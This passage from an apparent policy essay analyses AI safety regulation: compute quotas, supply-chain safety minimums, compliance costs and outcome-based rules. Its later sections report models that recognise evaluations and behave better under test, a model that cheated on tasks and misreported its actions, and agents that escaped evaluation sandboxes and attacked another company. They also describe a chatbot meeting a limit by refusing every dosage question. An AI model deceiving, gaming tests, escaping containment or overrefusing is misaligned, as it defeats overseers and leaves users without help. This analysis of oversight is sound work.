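All four responses meet the quota, but protection ranges from 110 to 150. The company that relabels and the company that moves the money look the same in their accounts, but the users of the company that relabels are safer. A regulator who cracks down on relabelling could therefore lower protection if the company responds by moving real work. The company that adds the full 20 units is the safest of the four but has the lowest counted share, so a ranking by share would put it last.

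The fourth row shows the break-even point, where new money pays for half of the increase in counted work and protection stays at 130. In general, new money has to cover at least 1 − *a*/*b* of the increase to keep protection from falling. If uncounted work were four times as effective as counted work, that share would be three-quarters. If counted work were more effective than uncounted work, the quota would raise protection even within a fixed budget.

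Nobody can observe *a* and *b* for AI safety work, so a regulator can't calculate the break-even point in practice. The regulator can find out whether the company's total safety budget grew, but only if the company also records the uncounted work. (Suppliers and customers may change their own safety spending too, which the example ignores.)

Debates about quotas often overlook that a developer can meet a quota by moving compute from safety work the quota does not count. In Gan's model, extra safety compute can come only from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then slows down. Which loss is smaller depends largely on how much of the compute freed when capability research ends can go to customers. The model leaves out shifts within safety work because it treats all safety research as one quantity. A real developer's managers would probably find such a shift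 easier than disappointing customers or delaying the next model.

The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers would block one of these sources. But with 70% reserved for customers and 25% for published research, unpublished safety work would have to share the remaining 5% with capability research. A company that had been spending heavily on monitoring its own agents could lose much of that monitoring.

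### When a quota is worth having

The case for quotas is strongest when companies spend far too little on safety of any kind. Suppose another company spends 2 units on counted work and 5 on uncounted work, for a protection of 12. Even if it drops all its uncounted work to meet the quota of 30, its protection rises to 30. As long as the 30 units are genuine, the quota can reduce protection only at companies that start above 30. India's figures roughly fit this pattern, with large gains among companies that had spent little and smaller cuts among those that had spent most.

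It is hard to tell whether frontier developers resemble the company with 12 or the one with 130. A share of 5% or 6% of research compute is far below the one-third that Bengio and colleagues want, but it leaves out any safety work that developers do under other names. If there is little of this work, or competition will soon lead developers to cut it, a quota is worth the risk of displacement. If there is a lot, the case for a quota depends on what the quota would count.

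Quotas are also easier to check than most of the promises in a safety framework. Chips are physical objects, and a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. A clear definition and an auditor with access to the computing records would probably have settled the dispute over OpenAI's 20% pledge, and a law could require both. The auditor would still need the company's help, or a rule such as compulsory publication, to tell safety research from capability research.

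Safety also does not grow in proportion to safety compute. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety comes without dedicated compute, for instance from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Raising that share from 5% to 10% would then speed up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 25% would speed it up by about 60%. These figures rest on modeling assumptions, not measurements, but diminishing returns are plausible because a company told to quintuple its safety compute may not have enough good experiments or researchers to use it.

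Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by fixing a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, provided that the research does not advance capability. If it does, the quota can speed up the development it is meant to make safer. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecast that the 25% of compute its plan reserves for safety would advance capability as much as another 5% spent directly on capability research. Since the plan leaves only 5% for capability research, the safety quota would double the effective compute for it.

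## A safety minimum on one firm in the supply chain, and who bears the cost

Many AI products are built by two companies. A developer such as OpenAI trains a general model, and another company, here called the adapter, turns it into a product such as software that summarises doctors' notes. A safety requirement on one company can change how much safety work the other does. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) use game theory to model what happens when a regulator sets a safety minimum for one or both companies. They find that a low minimum on the adapter alone can leave the finished product less safe than no minimum would.

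### How the two firms choose

The developer moves first and brings the model to a safety level *g*. The adapter then raises it to a final level *s* or leaves it at *g*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms split the revenue in proportions agreed beforehand. Each firm pays for its own improvement, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement.

A worked case in the 2025 version of the paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, considers only safety and sets both firms' cost factors, and the revenue per unit of safety, to 1. If the developer's share of revenue is *d*, then

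developer's profit = *ds* − *g*²

adapter's profit = (1 − *d*)*s* − (*s* − *g*)²

Suppose the firms split revenue equally. Without a rule, the adapter adds 0.25 to the product's safety, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than it earns. It adds this amount however much the developer has added, so all the safety the developer adds carries through to the final product. The developer therefore adds 0.25 too. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

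Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.38, well below the level it had already reached. If the developer invests nothing, the adapter must reach 0.38 alone or leave the market. It stays because it still makes a small profit. The developer spends nothing and collects half of 0.38, or 0.19, slightly more than 0.1875. Without the rule, investing nothing would have earned the developer only 0.125, because the adapter would have stopped at 0.25.

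| Safety minimum | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit | Spent on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 0.38 for the product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 | 0.144 |
| 0.49 for the product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| 1 for the product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 | 0.586 |
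| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

(All rows keep the equal split. Apart from the first and last, they apply the paper's formulas to cases it does not work through in this form.)

With a minimum of 0.38, safety falls by 24% while the two firms together spend 16% more on it, because one firm doing all the work is more expensive than two firms doing half each. A regulator that tracked safety spending would record an improvement. The compliance rate would be 100% both before and after the rule, since the old product also exceeded 0.38.

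If revenue is split equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before, and a minimum of 0.50 or more can't reduce the product's safety below its old level. Laufer and colleagues find that the harmful range widens as the developer's share of revenue grows.

In the researchers' own example, with a minimum of 0.49, the firms also renegotiate the revenue split to maximise their combined profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and earns 0.37, nearly double its earlier profit, while the adapter earns nothing. Few real companies would sign that contract, but the researchers report that minimums also backfire under other standard bargaining rules. They prove that for any split that gives both firms a share, some weak minimum on the adapter backfires. The 2026 paper extends the result to games with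 both performance and safety, provided that the firms would invest in both without a rule and that improving one doesn't make the other too much more expensive. A minimum on the developer alone never backfires in their model.

### When a minimum helps both firms

In this example, a safety minimum of 1 on the adapter alone doubles the product's safety, but the adapter pays most of the cost and loses its whole profit. Requiring the developer to reach 0.5 as well leaves the product just as safe but shifts part of the cost to the developer, and both firms earn more than they did without any rule.

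Both firms can gain from a restriction because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work brings in, so each does too little. A private promise to do 0.5 each would not last. Once the developer had done its part, the adapter would earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 by adding the promised 0.5, and the developer would expect this. A legal minimum on both makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation, although an established company may also want rules that its smaller rivals can't afford.

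### What the result depends on

The backfire requires that the adapter can make up for whatever safety work the developer leaves undone. In the model, a unit of safety is the same whoever supplies it. But Laufer himself points out in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, that a medical software company cannot easily identify vulnerabilities it inherits from the base model. If so, a developer that does less safety work could do more damage than the model predicts, because the adapter's product might pass its required tests with an undetected flaw.

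Other simplifications exaggerate the effect. The model has a single developer, whereas a real adapter that suddenly had to do all the safety work could switch to a rival developer. A real developer also sells to companies outside the rule. If it neglected safety to exploit a rule on medical software, its AI would also appeal less to law firms, unless it kept two versions. The model's regulator also measures safety perfectly, so nobody can comply by relabelling. Laufer and colleagues present their findings as a range of possible outcomes, not a measurement of any existing law.

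The EU's AI Act places duties on both developers and adapters, but one provision lets developers leave compliance work to adapters. A company that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one becomes legally responsible for it, and the original provider must help it comply. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the original provider escapes this duty if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore shift the work to the adapter. It might also stop risky adaptations, if adapters obey it.

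### A model in which weak rules are harmless

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reached a different result with one developer and several competing adapters. The adapters might be travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but they bear the losses when it makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies add their own safety training and compete for customers.

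In Tsoy's model, each agency raises the AI model's safety to a target, the point at which more training data would cost more than the accidents it prevents. A legal minimum below that target changes nothing, and one above it raises safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A more specific reason is that Laufer and colleagues' adapter adds the same 0.25 whatever level of safety the developer chooses, until a rule makes it fill the gap. Tsoy's agencies fill the gap even without a rule, so a weak minimum gives the developer no new opportunity to do less. Neither paper has data on which kind of adapter is more common.

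In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum on the developer can raise the developer's measured safety work without making the final product safer. In an invented example, an agency wants 100 units of safety in its chatbot, and the developer supplies 30, so the agency adds 70. If a rule makes the developer supply 60, the agency adds only 40. An audit would show that the developer's safety work had doubled, but the chatbot would be no safer. It would become safer only if the developer had to supply more than 100. The rule could still be worthwhile at 60, because one developer's training serves every agency and saves each of them money.

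Competition has two opposing effects on the agencies' investment in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. But more competitors also mean fewer sales for each agency, which lowers the profit-maximising level of investment. The developer invests more when it has more customers, but its investment may still be too low because it receives in fees only part of what its work is worth to the agencies. Together they would be willing to pay for more of that work, but each negotiates alone.

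A subsidy can correct this if it goes to the right firm. While the agencies are still doing safety work, subsidising them raises the total. A small subsidy to the developer at that stage mostly replaces the agencies' work. Once the developer does so much that the agencies have stopped, only a subsidy to the developer helps. Fines for accidents increase safety without public money but lower profits, and very strict rules could drive the developer out of the market or lead agencies to stop using the chatbot. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

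*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) also finds that subsidies work only in some conditions, though it studies consumers' gains from price and quality, not safety. Subsidies for computing power, such as the 100 million yuan a year Beijing's city government has committed, help consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Policies that make adapters compete on quality always help consumers, but the adapters earn less and the developer earns more.

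### Fixed costs and small companies

In all three models, a company pays more only if it does more. Real compliance also has fixed costs, which a company pays once however many products it sells, such as the cost of a quality management system (a set of written procedures for designing, testing and recording). Per-system costs, such as testing and documenting each product, grow with the number of products.

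In this invented example, each AI system brings in €2 million a year. The fixed cost is €260,000, and each system costs another €30,000.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 1 | 20 |
| Sales | €2 million | €40 million |
| Fixed cost | €260,000 | €260,000 |
| Per-system costs | €30,000 | €600,000 |
| Total as a share of sales | 14.5% | 2.2% |

The per-system cost is 1.5% of sales for both companies, but the fixed cost is 13% of sales for the small one and 0.65% for the large one. If the small company earned a 10% profit on sales before the rule, it will lose money under the rule unless it raises its price, and its larger rival has much less need to raise its own.

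Small companies that can't afford the fixed costs of compliance may stop selling, which can also raise the compliance rate among the remaining companies. Customers are safer if the companies that left sold dangerous products, but fixed costs drive out small companies whether or not their products are safe. Exit can happen on a large scale. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a study which found that Europe's data-protection law caused about a third of the apps on Google's store to disappear.

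### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

The best-known estimates of the Act's cost date from 2021, when it was still a proposal. A study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies put the cost of compliance at 17% of total investment in AI, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service. A report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* says a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

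CEPS (2021) objected that the €400,000 figure misused its estimates. It had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is €401,400, which is probably where the figure came from. CEPS pointed out that only a company without such a system pays the full amount, and that later products cost less once the system exists.

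Commission staff left the quality system out of their cost estimate. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that they thought including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had one. Mueller included it. Both choices can be reasonable, because a maker of medical devices probably has a quality system and a new company selling hiring software may not. The Commission's choice suits an estimate of the total cost to Europe, but it hides the cost to newcomers, who are the most likely to give up.

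Industry figures are similar in size. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine article critical of the Act, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which represents AI companies. The study gives an operating cost of €300,000 a year, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff, though some of these amounts may overlap.

Compliance takes a much smaller share of spending for developers of general models. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo written while the EU was negotiating the final text, assumed that five people would work full time for three months on each model, at San Francisco salaries. If each person cost $300,000 a year, the work would cost $375,000, or less than 0.4% of the cost of a model that takes $100 million to train. The memo also counted outside evaluations, which would add to the total.

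These figures are all forecasts, and nobody can compare them with companies' accounts yet because the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Still, the forecasts suggest that developers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small adapters can, which strengthens the case for giving developers duties of their own.

### Cheaper checks and cheaper paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, argue that AI will lower these costs. AI agents could test a model for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law, train staff and answer regulators' questions. Some costs would remain, because agents can't physically guard a data centre, some tests need people, and software can't shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a release.

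This would mostly help small companies, because much of the fixed cost is office work. If AI cut the fixed cost in the example above from €260,000 to €26,000, compliance would cost the small company 2.8% of its sales and the large one 1.6%.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting AI models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect only once the government had found a tool that identifies such models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, costs no more than $10,000 per model and is available to every company.

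Suppose companies submit 1,000 models, of which five are dangerous. A tool with 1% error rates would flag about 15, and about 10 of those would be false alarms. People could review that many by hand, and O'Keefe and Frazier would require the tool to explain its analysis to make that review possible.

Proving the tool's accuracy is harder. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find that it caught every one. Such a collection may not exist, and creating one would itself be dangerous. A strict trigger might therefore delay the law indefinitely. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that dangerous abilities could arrive before the tools that detect them, and that the value of a trigger depends on whether policymakers are more afraid of regulating too early or too late.

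AI also makes it easier to produce the required number of documents without doing any real checks. The customers' reports in the Delve case, if the allegations are true, are an early example. Whether a company does a real check depends on how much more work it takes than the paperwork alone. In an invented example, a real check would be worth 40 hours of work to a company because it reduces failures and complaints.

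| | Hours for a real check | Hours for paperwork alone | Extra hours for the real check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| AI does only the paperwork | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| AI does the paperwork and most of the check | 20 | 1 | 19 |

The company chooses the real check only in the last row. Making the check cheaper matters much more than making the paperwork almost free, because the paperwork was already so cheap. On these numbers, automation is more likely to improve compliance than to reduce it to paperwork, as long as AI can do the check. Where the check needs people, such as a nurse who watches how surgeons use a checklist, AI lowers only the cost of the paperwork, and a requirement that counts documents becomes even easier to meet without doing the work they describe.

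Documents also lose some of their value as evidence. If an AI agent can write a 60-page risk assessment in a minute, the assessment no longer shows that a team spent a month on risk. A regulator who receives thousands of these assessments will need software to read them. O'Keefe and Frazier expect regulators to use AI too, which should help them find contradictions and copied passages, but a consistent and original report can still describe a test that nobody ran.

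They also suggest rewarding companies that properly use approved compliance software. Such companies might face fewer inspections, or courts might presume they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. A company that gave the software incomplete or misleading information would lose this protection, but the regulator would often need an inspection to discover that, and the reward could make inspections less frequent. Inspecting a random sample of companies that use the software would preserve some chance of catching such companies and show how often the software passes companies that an inspector would fail.

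## Requirements set on results: safety tests and incident counts

An outcome-based requirement, which legal scholars call performance-based regulation, sets the result and lets each company choose how to reach it. The standard example is a limit on the pollution a car may emit. Under such a rule, a 60-page risk assessment that an AI agent wrote in a minute does not count toward compliance. The safety minimums in the supply-chain models were also outcome-based, but those models assumed that the regulator could enforce them perfectly. A real regulator first has to find a way to measure the result.

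### Why rules about results can fail

In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Cary Coglianese, who helped to define management-based rules, calls the supposed superiority of performance standards largely theoretical. Researchers know surprisingly little about how they work in practice. Some companies use the freedom these standards allow to falsify results. Others meet the standard honestly but in whatever way costs them least, which Coglianese compares to teaching to the test. Flexible rules don't end disputes either, since businesses and environmental groups have both sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) over its emission limits.

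A rule that requires one result can also make another worse. American regulators required medicines to come in child-resistant containers. Many adults also struggled to open them, and some left the bottles open afterward, which made poisoning more likely. Early air bags had to protect a crash-test dummy the size of an average man, and the bags that passed this test put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

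An AI rule could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rule lets a medical chatbot give dangerous advice in at most one conversation in 1,000. The developer can meet that limit by making the chatbot refuse every question about doses, and some patients will then guess how much to take.

In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) says regulators should compare performance-based rules with the alternatives and pay close attention to how they would enforce each one. He does not reject performance-based rules.

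### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory. The limit that mattered for diesels was on nitrogen oxides, which help form harmful ozone. Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It ran the emissions controls fully only during the test, which probably improved fuel economy and performance the rest of the time.

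According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars sold in the United States from model years 2009 to 2016 had software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They had all passed the test, so a compliance rate based on it would have shown nothing wrong.

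Outsiders discovered the problem by measuring the same pollutant on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired researchers at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The Volkswagens passed on the rollers. The researchers then drove the cars between Southern California and Seattle with sensors on board. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, while the BMW stayed at or below it. The BMW's result showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the road, so the equipment was not simply reading too high.

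Makers of heavy truck engines had settled similar EPA charges in 1998. Their engines met the limit at the speeds and loads used in the test, then switched to a more polluting mode on long drives. According to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, the trucks released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

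*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, points out that the law already banned such "defeat devices". The ban did little good while regulators relied on a predictable test. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

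The Volkswagen case also shows an advantage of outcome-based requirements. The rule limited emissions, which anyone with the right sensors could measure on a public road. Dangerous behaviour by an AI model is harder to measure in real use, because the developer holds most of the records.

### Models that recognise a test

A rule might let an AI model pass if it deceives the user in no more than 10% of test scenarios. As with the emissions test, a model could pass by detecting the test and behaving better during it. Nobody would have to write software for this, because the model may learn to do it in training.

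In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. The real sessions came from public sources, so the models might do worse on a company's private traffic. The question also prompted the models to consider whether a session was a test, which they may not do unasked.

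Models sometimes say unprompted that they think they are being tested, but counting these remarks gives a poor estimate of how often they think so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute questioned two versions of Anthropic's Claude after each exchange.

Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests as tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. According to the same 2026 paper, the share of tests in which the model suggested, without being asked, that it was being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who only searched the models' written reasoning for remarks about tests would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

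Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published work on training models not to act covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert behaviour increased when the OpenAI and Apollo researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the measured improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

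A benchmark for AI that controls robots gives weaker evidence. In *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how obvious the hazards were. *SayDo* concludes that suspicion probably did not systematically change the results. In one run, the model's reasoning noted that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but concluded that the robot was probably expected to pour, and the model poured.

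Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a model could pass a safety test but exceed the test's limit in real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the rule allows 10%. If other evidence suggests that scheming is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the true rate would be 25%. Running the same test 100 times as often would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

A model's pass rate can also rise just because the model recognises more of the tests. Suppose two models have the institute's two recognition rates, and each misbehaves in 25% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the tests it does.

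| | Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use | Pass mark of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 12.5% | 21.9% | 25% | Fails |
| Newer model | 45.5% | 13.6% | 25% | Passes |

The newer model is no safer, so this is metric inflation under a rule about results. (The 25% is invented, and no evidence shows that either version of Claude behaves this way.)

### One model, three scores

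A test's result can also depend on a choice the evaluator has to make. METR estimates an AI agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks.

| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
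|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR trusts |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of what the model can do. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

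If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the standard method but not under either alternative. The standard method is sensible for estimating what a model can do without cheating, but in a law it would favour models that cheat, because it counts each cheating attempt as a failure, which lowers the model's measured time horizon. Counting those attempts as successes would credit a model with work it never did. A legislature could fix the method in advance, but the time horizon would still be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

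### The release that OpenAI shelved

Tests can also stop a release. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that it sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

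The model had improved in another respect, giving up less often on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A single score combining the two could have risen.

A failed test is usually better evidence than a passed one. If models tend to behave better when they recognise a test, a model that misbehaves anyway probably has a real problem. But as Li and colleagues note, a model might misbehave in a simulation because nothing there has consequences.

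OpenAI gave up a product launch because of the decision, so the tests were more than a formality. But a metric that counted the models tested before release would give GPT-6.1 Astra the same credit as a model whose developer ignored a bad result. OpenAI also set the standard itself and could lower it for the next model, as developers can already do with their safety frameworks.

### Charging providers to take the test

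An outside regulator has to set a pass mark for companies that know more about their models than it does. It also sees only a limited sample of each model's behaviour, so some bad models will pass by luck and some good ones will fail. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) look for rules under which providers of bad models choose to stay out of the market, without driving away providers of good models.

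In their scheme, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on the test results. In one of their experiments, the fee is 15 and a licence is worth at most 250. Suppose, for simplicity, that a pass earns the full 250 and a failure earns nothing. A provider with a bad model breaks even if it passes 15 ÷ 250, or 6%, of the time. The regulator therefore needs a test that bad models pass no more than 6% of the time and good models pass more often. Repeated attempts don't help a provider with a bad model, because the provider pays the fee each time.

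The test must be much stricter when the market is worth more. If a licence to sell a frontier model were worth $10 billion and the fee were $10 million, the test could let bad models pass no more than once in 1,000 attempts. The regulator could raise the fee instead, but that would keep out small companies.

The paper's main result is that, in the basic version of its theoretical model, the scheme works only if every random mixture of models that fail the rule also fails it. For example, a rule might require a diagnostic tool to be right for at least 70% of men and at least 70% of women. Model A is right for 90% of men and 60% of women, and model B is the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each patient to A or B at random, with equal probability, is right for 75% of each group and meets the rule.

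No licence can handle this case correctly. The company's expected profit from the mixture is the average of its expected profits from A and B, so a scheme that makes A and B unprofitable also makes the mixture unprofitable. An honest competitor with one model that is right for 75% of each group would be unprofitable too, because its test results look the same as the mixture's.

Singh and colleagues treat the mixture as a way around the rule, since neither model has improved. But a regulator who cares only about the result might accept it, because men and women both get the accuracy the rule requires. A harder problem is that the condition usually fails when a provider must meet every one of several separate criteria, as many proposed AI rules require. The regulator can treat the mixtures as failures, which excludes some good providers, or replace the criteria with a weighted average, which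 lets a good score for one group offset a bad score for another.

The paper also tested licences on image classifiers that sort bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. A classifier that relied heavily on the background never earned back its fee of 15, while one trained to avoid that reliance reached the maximum of 250.

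The scheme assumes that providers know how good their models are and that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. The first assumption is reasonable when the risk is bias in a diagnostic tool, but no developer knows the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe. The second is doubtful for any model that can tell when it is being tested.

### What a clean record proves

Counting incidents in real use avoids artificial tests, and a rule could require a developer to stay below some number of incidents. But a count of zero proves less than it seems to. If each use of a system fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

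(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

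Even 30,000 trials without a failure may not be enough for a popular product. If people use a system ten million times a day, a failure rate of 0.01% means 1,000 failures a day. That may be tolerable for wrong restaurant bookings but not for help with a biological weapon.

A strict pass mark also rejects good systems. If the rule allows a failure rate of 1% and requires 300 tests in a row without a failure, a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time. A developer that can test privately and report only its best run can raise its chance of passing by repeating the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about an even chance of at least one clean run in 14 attempts.

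Counting incidents is of almost no use for rare catastrophes. Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 20 chance. After five years, the first has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the second a 77% chance, so a regulator can learn very little from a clean record about which developer is safer. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a disaster, and the system under study would change with each new model, every few months. A record that distinguished the two developers would probably include a disaster that the rule was meant to prevent.

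The arithmetic also assumes that failures are independent. Copies of one model share its flaws, so 30,000 trials that all lack the trigger for a flaw provide no more evidence about it than one trial does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents exchanged messages and acted together, so counting them as 1,200 separate trials would badly misstate how much evidence they provided.

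### Incidents that nobody has counted yet

A published incident count equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share the company detects and the share of those it discloses. A more dangerous developer can therefore publish a lower count than a safer one if it detects or discloses a small enough share of its incidents.

| | Actual incidents | Share detected | Share of detected incidents disclosed | Published count |
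|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with good monitoring | 10 | 90% | 100% | 9 |
| Developer with poor monitoring | 40 | 20% | 50% | 4 |

If the second developer improved its monitoring and detected 80% of its incidents, its published count would rise from 4 to 16. A rule that punished high counts would give it a reason not to improve its monitoring.

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 were discovered in different ways. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, and it reported the incident on 25 September, according to Mint. In the July attack, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according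 to its August 2026 technical report on the incident.

Other cases emerge only when a company looks back through its records. Rai mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed a database belonging to an Australian health system. OpenAI has been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and said it may find more incidents. A ranking of developers by incident count at the end of the summer would have needed revising, while a company that never did such a review would have kept its place. State laws require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but developers can report only the incidents they notice.

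Companies may also influence what counts as an incident. California publishes how often human drivers had to take over from self-driving cars during road tests, and some companies advertise the distance between takeovers. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by a safety consultant, argues that the figure depends on how aggressively a company tests and how it defines a takeover. A company that tests on quiet roads in good weather can report a long distance between takeovers without having a better car.

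### Liability and insurance

Liability makes developers pay for harm they have caused, without setting a threshold for acceptable results. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, including those no test covers. But this incentive is too weak if victims can't trace the harm to the developer or the developer can't afford to pay.

In a hypothetical example, a developer with assets of $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year would remove the risk. Society should want the safeguard because the expected damage is $100 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof), so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, which is less than the safeguard costs.

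Insurance can correct this only if the premium depends on what the company does. The table assumes the law requires cover for the full $100 billion and leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with the safeguard | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10 million | $50 million | No |
| Insurance, premium based on the company's own risk | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
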